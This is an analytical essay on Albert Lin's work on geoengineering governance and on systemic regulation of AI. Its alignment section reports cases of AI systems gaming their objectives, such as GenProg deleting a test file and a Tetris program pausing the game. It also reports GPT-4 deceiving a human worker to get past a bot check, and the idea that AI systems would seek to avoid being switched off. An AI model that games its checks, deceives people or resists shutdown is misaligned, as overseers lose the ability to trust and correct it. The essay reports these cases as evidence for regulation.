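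International law covered little geoengineering research or use. The countries in the London Convention and Protocol, which restrict dumping at sea, had opposed ocean fertilisation except for legitimate research. In 2013 they adopted an amendment that would make permits compulsory once enough countries ratified it. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had discouraged geoengineering more broadly, but their decision is not binding and the United States is not a party. No treaty body had clear responsibility for experiments in the stratosphere.

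### The missing pieces

Most proposals for governing research would have reviewed each experiment for physical danger. Lin (2016), in *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, argues that this overlooks three risks that come from the research as a whole: moral hazard, international conflict and lock-in. A long series of experiments as harmless as SPICE might still make deployment more likely.

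Conflict could begin before any country deployed geoengineering, if one took another's field tests as preparation for acting alone. Lin is less sure about the use of geoengineering as a weapon, since it may never be precise enough to be useful in war.

Lock-in happens when a technology becomes hard to abandon because companies, officials and everyday habits depend on it. Fossil fuels are the standard example. For geoengineering, lock-in could start during research, as scientists and firms gain a stake in continuing it and attention to one technique crowds out alternatives. To judge the danger, Lin borrows warning signs from studies of nuclear power and other technologies. These signs include high capital costs, long development times, hype, and organisations with a single mission.

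Stratospheric particles show several of these signs. A leading advocate thought a working system was at least two decades away. Deployment might need special aircraft making hundreds or thousands of flights a day, and the companies and agencies running them would have a strong interest in keeping them flying. Stopping would then be dangerous in itself because of the termination problem. Lin devoted a 2020 article, *Avoiding Lock-In of Solar Geoengineering*, to lock-in. McKinnon (2019) goes further than Lin's 2016 article, arguing that research cannot be justified unless its governance can detect, slow or stop lock-in, because future people would bear the consequences.

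The argument is strong for deployment but weaker for small experiments. Protests were enough to stop SPICE, and public money for field research stayed scarce, which suggests that early research was not yet hard to stop. Lin would reply that the time to act is before large budgets and companies exist.

Lin's main remedy is an ongoing technology assessment. American law already requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, but the courts rarely make them study a group of related projects together. Lin's assessment would cover all geoengineering research, including privately funded work and ideally work abroad, and compare geoengineering with other responses to climate change. Members of the public would take part, and analysts would write scenarios of how the technology might develop. He suggests that the EPA or the GAO run the assessment, because a new agency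 devoted to geoengineering might come to depend on the research continuing.

The results would guide three kinds of safeguard. Governments would favour techniques that people can try locally and reverse quickly, such as putting light-coloured material on ice to slow its melting. They would spread short, limited grants among many researchers so that no single technique gained a powerful constituency. They would also consider moratoria on deployment and, during the first assessment, on outdoor tests of stratospheric particles. Lin thought a ban on all field research unlikely and hard to enforce, since researchers could move abroad or describe their work as something else.

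Lin admits that funding many techniques could worsen the moral hazard by suggesting that many fixes are on the way. A larger problem is that the assessment is not binding. Congress had already closed one assessment office, and a government keen on geoengineering could ignore a critical report. The moratorium on deployment would protect more, because anyone who wanted to deploy would have to lift it or openly break it.

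### The National Academies report

In December 2020, Congress renewed funding for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to study stratospheric particles. According to Legal Planet's *The U.S. Government Is Researching Solar Geoengineering. Now What?* (2021), many people saw the programme, begun a year earlier, as the first federal research project on reflecting sunlight. Three months after the renewal, the National Academies committee on which Lin served published *Reflecting Sunlight*. The committee's task was to propose a research agenda and rules for the research.

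The committee recommended a federal programme costing $100 million to $200 million over five years, a large increase on existing spending. The programme should study whether the technology was a good idea without working towards deployment or displacing other climate research. Researchers could release substances outdoors only if models, laboratory work and existing observations could not supply the information, and they would need permits and impact assessments. The committee also asked for "exit ramps", criteria and procedures for ending a line of research, for instance if it revealed unacceptable risks. In 2016 Lin had recommended planning exit strategies, but the committee did not adopt his idea of a moratorium on stratospheric field tests.

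Jennie Stephens and co-authors attacked the report in *The Dangers of Mainstreaming Solar Geoengineering*. Their strongest criticism concerns power. A recommendation from the National Academies, whatever its conditions, makes a fringe idea look like a normal policy option. The committee could not bind later governments, armed forces or fossil fuel companies to those conditions. An American programme would also give one rich country a head start with a technology that affects everyone.

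Lin and the philosopher Marion Hourdequin, who had also served on the committee, replied in 2022. The best argument for their position draws on points Lin had made in 2016. Private donors were already paying for research, including $4.6 million from Bill Gates, so refusing a public programme would leave that work under weaker public control. A lack of research might not prevent deployment either, because a government desperate about heat or crop failures could use a technique nobody had properly tested. Lin had also acknowledged the counterargument that research would leave large uncertainties and might create false confidence.

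The reply makes a persuasive case for rules but does not show that they would work. An exit ramp works only if someone independent of the programme decides when to use it. Lin himself took this position in 2013, when he argued that bodies with no stake in the technology should make the decisions.

### State bans and the present rules

Harvard researchers postponed a planned solar geoengineering balloon experiment in Sweden in 2021 after opposition from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and others. They abandoned it in 2024. Lin used the postponement in a Slate article to argue that research was necessary but could not succeed without strong governance and public engagement, according to UC Davis School of Law's *In Slate Op-Ed, Professor Lin Calls for Robust Governance of Solar Geoengineering*. His *Public Engagement and Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2025) addresses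 the public's role in the other branch of geoengineering.

American politicians then moved towards banning geoengineering. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2025. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* describes a surge of such state bills and attributes it partly to the "chemtrails" theory, the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret spraying programme. The EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, also targeted a tiny start-up that claimed to be doing geoengineering. Legal Planet had earlier criticised a small firm's plan to sell carbon credits for spraying particles into the stratosphere.

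In 2016, Lin mentioned the chemtrails theory as a sign of public distrust, but he thought a broad ban was unlikely because researchers and powerful countries would oppose it. An international ban remains unlikely, and Britain began funding small outdoor experiments in 2025. Within the United States, states have passed bans without the assessment Lin wanted first. These bans can stop a local experiment, but they do not identify which techniques are dangerous, and a state has no power over particles that another country releases.

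## The case for regulating AI as a technology

Lin wanted rules for nanomaterials and geoengineering while people could still change how those technologies developed. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue for the same approach to AI. They call for systemic regulation, which covers AI as a technology, from research and training onward, as well as its uses. A rule about uses might forbid employers to screen job applicants with biased software, while systemic regulation would also let an agency inspect the software during development and perhaps stop it. The three do not say who wrote which part, so this section attributes the paper's views to all of them.

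### Harms now and later

They start with harms that AI was already causing. Amazon's hiring algorithm rated women lower because the records it learned from were mostly of men. The retailer Target worked out from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant, and its coupons revealed it before she had told her father. Criminals could pay $100 a month for WormGPT, a program that wrote scam emails.

The authors worry most about the effect of such systems once they are widespread. An applicant rejected by one biased manager can look for another job, but that is harder if every employer's software has learned from similar records. Once anyone can fake a voice or a face, people may stop trusting genuine calls too.

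Their list of future harms is longer. AI could displace well-educated workers, who couldn't escape by getting more education as earlier generations did. Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start and assassinations harder to trace, and better surveillance could help dictators find their opponents. If someone can use AI to generate ten thousand objections to a bill in a minute or two, receiving that many will not impress a legislator.

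### The alignment problem

Some harms would not require a malicious user. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people and societies actually want. The authors think lawyers already know a version of this problem. The bank Wells Fargo, for example, rewarded staff for the number of accounts customers opened, and staff opened millions of fake ones.

AI designers also have to set goals that only approximate what they want. Researchers told GenProg, a program that repairs software, to make output match a test file, and it deleted the file. A Tetris program rewarded for lasting as long as possible paused the game. A painter hired to "paint the house white" would know not to paint the windows, but nobody can write down every such exception for a machine.

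The authors add two ideas from AI theory. Instrumental convergence is the claim that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a very capable system might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. The authors found little evidence that models of the time sought power, but more evidence that they could deceive. In one test, GPT-4 told an online worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a puzzle meant to keep bots out. They warn that the details of this test are unclear.

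They do not think a large AI calamity is likely, and they think extinction is even less likely. They still take both risks seriously, partly because many specialists do. In a survey released in January 2024, more than half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would leave humanity extinct or severely disempowered. This is weak evidence, because nobody has a record of forecasting such things correctly, and the authors advise against relying on any one survey.

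All this describes AI in 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 was the most advanced language model they knew of, and they wrote that no expert they knew thought it capable of causing a catastrophe. That reassurance is out of date, because by June 2026 the US government was restricting newer models over security fears.

### Why rules on uses fall short

The authors give four reasons for not relying only on rules about how AI is used. Some risks come with the technology itself. For example, a system that can infer private facts from harmless data threatens privacy no matter who runs it. Passing a separate law for each risk would also be slow and leave gaps, while one approval process could check for many risks at once.

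Their third reason is that developers lose control of a general-purpose model once they release it. People downloaded one language model, BERT, 38 million times in February 2024, and someone who runs a copy at home leaves almost no trace. Finally, harms will appear that no legislator has foreseen, and oversight of the whole system might catch some of them.

The point about release is the most persuasive, because the law has much less control over a model after it is released. The point about unforeseen harms is weaker, since inspectors will not test for a harm they have not imagined. Still, an agency that already has authority over a model can respond to such a harm without waiting for a new statute.

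Writers at the time disagreed about whether to concentrate on present harms such as bias or on extinction, which the authors call a false choice. They argue that laws on present harms would give legislators something to amend when new dangers appeared, and that fear of catastrophe could win support for rules that also cover bias and fraud. The argument seems right about building a coalition, but an agency with a limited budget would still have to decide which risks to test for first.

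### Precaution and maximin

Regulators usually compare a rule's costs with its benefits, but for AI both are uncertain. The authors therefore favour a precautionary approach, as Lin had for nanomaterials. Their version is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They draw mainly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

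An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows what the rule does:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated AI | 100 | −1000 |
| Regulated AI | 60 | −50 |

Under maximin, only the right-hand column matters, and regulation is the better choice because −50 is better than −1000. The choice would be the same whether the chance of the bad outcome was one in two or one in a million.

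Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If the chance of the bad outcome is *p*, the expected value of unregulated AI is 100 − 1100*p* and that of regulated AI is 60 − 110*p*. Regulation has the higher expected value when 990*p* is more than 40, or when *p* is above about 4 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected value is 89 without regulation and 58.9 with it. At 10 per cent, it is −10 without regulation and 49 with it.

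On these numbers, people who accept the surveyed researchers' figure of 10 per cent do not need maximin. The rule matters only to people who think the danger is much smaller. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand would give up about 39 points of expected value by following the rule.

The example also assumes that regulation makes the worst outcome milder, but regulation might only make it rarer. Suppose the worst outcome is −1000 with or without regulation, but regulation halves its probability from 10 to 5 per cent. Maximin, the paper's chosen rule, now rates the two options as equal. Expected value is still higher with regulation, at 7 compared with −10. Since testing and licensing work largely by making disasters rarer, expected value may support the paper's proposals better than maximin does.

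AI Snake Oil, a publication by computer scientists, argued that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to guide policy. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) defended maximin against this argument, replying that governments already act on rough estimates about pandemics and climate change. He proposed estimating the risk from AI by multiplying the chances that someone builds a system more capable than humans, that it is misaligned, and that it then wipes out humanity.

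Multiplying made-up chances of 50, 40 and 20 per cent gives 4 per cent. If each figure could be half or double that, the result could be anything from 0.5 to 32 per cent, which doesn't help us decide whether we are above or below the 4 per cent threshold. Tokson is right that a rough estimate is better than none, but the more he trusts such estimates, the less reason he has to use a rule that ignores them.

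### Whether caution gives up too much

Critics say that this much caution would forfeit enormous benefits. The authors reply that many of these benefits bring harms with them, as when economic growth comes with unemployment. But the harms are far less obvious for other benefits they list, such as earlier diagnosis of disease and better prediction of natural disasters. The authors also reply that regulation is not a ban, and a review lasting a few months would indeed forfeit much less than a ban would.

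They also argue that it can be worth giving up huge gains to prevent extinction, because human life is already valuable and people will keep inventing things without superhuman AI. This argument is convincing for extinction, as long as the risk is more than trivial, but it does not extend to smaller disasters, from which societies can recover.

The authors add that governments could relax the rules and let AI help if an asteroid or a deadly pandemic threatened humanity. That would work only if a capable enough system already existed or someone could build one in time. They raise this problem in a footnote and answer that slightly better preparation for uncertain threats cannot justify having no regulation. That is fair, but it leaves open how strict the regulation should be.

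Their last reply is that there is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, since future generations can always choose to speed up. I think this may be the best of the four arguments because it does not depend on maximin. A society can still build the technology after waiting ten years, but not after going extinct. Waiting also harms people, such as patients who die before a cure arrives, so the argument works best for delays that researchers use to make AI safer.

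### Seven principles, the courts and other countries

The authors offer seven principles for American law:

1. Regulate AI as a technology and not solely through its applications.
2. Require official approval before companies develop or deploy AI systems, with oversight of design, objectives, training and testing.
3. Make domestic rules compatible with international ones, but do not wait for other countries.
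4. Fund alignment research, and perhaps require AI companies to invest in it.
5. Use several kinds of regulation, so that one failure does not lead to catastrophe.
6. Restrict or prohibit the most obvious routes to harm, including voice-cloning tools, AI that repeatedly improves itself, and highly autonomous systems. Be cautious about letting developers publish their models openly.
7. Let the states experiment alongside the federal government.

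The authors use an accident at OpenAI to argue for oversight of training. A coding error reversed a model's objective, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to mark lowest. They think regulators should treat this as a major accident. A rule about uses would not have covered it, because nobody was using the model yet.

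Prior approval faces the objection that Lin himself made in 2007 to a similar plan for nanotechnology, which was that nobody could yet produce the necessary test results. The three authors say that alignment has no known solution, so an AI company could not prove that an advanced model was aligned. An agency would have to refuse every such model or accept weaker evidence, and the authors do not say how much evidence would be enough. They also suggest requiring approval to use AI "in a new context", which could overwhelm an agency with applications unless it exempted ordinary uses.

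Courts would support the agencies. Lawsuits can compensate victims, expose a dangerous system sooner than lobbying would, and give developers a reason to test. The authors note that many scholars favour strict liability, which does not require a plaintiff to prove that the developer was careless. But they expect victims to have trouble tracing harm to a particular wrongdoer, the same difficulty that led Lin to propose levies on polluters in 2005. They also want judges to review sensitive material in private, so a trial does not reveal how to build a dangerous model.

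The five methods they describe for international governance include transparency and opacity measures, which would register developers while keeping dangerous technical details secret. Harmonisation would bring national rules closer together, so companies would gain less by moving to a lax country. Soft law consists of standards that bind nobody directly, such as the Helsinki guidelines on medical research, which journals enforce by requiring researchers to comply. Hard law means treaties, which bind states but take years to negotiate and are difficult to change.

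The remaining method is technology assessment, for which the notes cite Lin's earlier work. Note 363 cites his 2016 article on geoengineering research for the claim that assessments can involve the public, identify risks and analyse where a technology is heading. Note 364 cites *Technology Assessment 2.0* for the idea that policymakers can use the results to reshape the technology. The authors' main example is a series of safety assessments of genetically modified organisms by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Regulators read these widely, yet national rules still differ a great deal, and the authors concede that assessment alone may not lead to regulation.

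They also acknowledge problems with copying the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors look for physical nuclear material held by states, but private companies build much of AI, and developers might spread training across many sites to avoid detection.

### Regulating uses instead

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that Congress should regulate uses of AI, such as making credit decisions and screening job applicants, rather than the technology itself. Arbel and colleagues call this "myopic". IBM had a commercial interest in the position, but researchers have since made a more careful case for a similar view.

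*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), by Wang, Barocas and two colleagues, starts from the difference between software that predicts and software that generates. Programs that score job applicants and borrowers both help people make decisions about others, so one rule against discrimination can cover both. A generative model can write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, and each use carries different dangers. A rule for all these uses has to rely on what they share, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and those features reveal little about the harm the model may do.

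They also doubt that tests before release can show how a model will behave, because users can adapt it afterwards. They would focus rules on uses and impact, and examine the whole chain of events that leads to a harm.

California's Senate Bill 1047 illustrates the disagreement. It would have required safety assessments for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Tokson called it a small step in the right direction, while Wang and Barocas use it as an example of the limits of testing. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which beat leading models from only a few months earlier on one benchmark. The bill would not have covered R1, because training it took only about 3 per cent of the threshold number of operations.

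This is a good argument against fixed thresholds, but an agency with power to approve models could update its thresholds. Rules on uses look better for hiring and lending, where the harm comes from a decision and the employer or bank is easy to find. They do much less about a model that goes wrong in training, or about someone who wants to make a weapon and will ignore the rules. That supports requiring approval for the few most capable models, with rules on uses for the rest. Arbel and colleagues accept that some rules should target particular uses, but they would extend approval much further.

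### Approval without a published rule

By 2026, the US government was practising a version of the official approval of AI models that a law journal article had proposed in 2024. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on government access to advanced models before release, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand after technology leaders objected. According to the legal site Lawfare, one concern was that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, in June 2026, which cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

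The concern was justified. That same month the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Reports from think tanks with quite different politics agree that the system is not truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a framework that is "voluntary" in name only.

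Officials reportedly finished that framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it. The group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

This differs considerably from what Arbel and colleagues proposed. They wanted companies to justify a system on grounds such as safety, accuracy and non-discrimination, but a company cannot prepare for criteria it has not seen. They also wanted oversight to begin before training, not shortly before release. The emergency rules that Lin defended in 2016 skip public comment, but even they would be published. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order had created the basis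 for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

The authors' caution about openly published models also faces a constitutional obstacle. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as speech. Either way, Vagle (2026) would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, as he sets out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

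Arbel has since argued in AI Frontiers that the government should have the right to pause AI. That power would come closer to the article's second principle than the June order does, because officials could step in before a dangerous model was finished.
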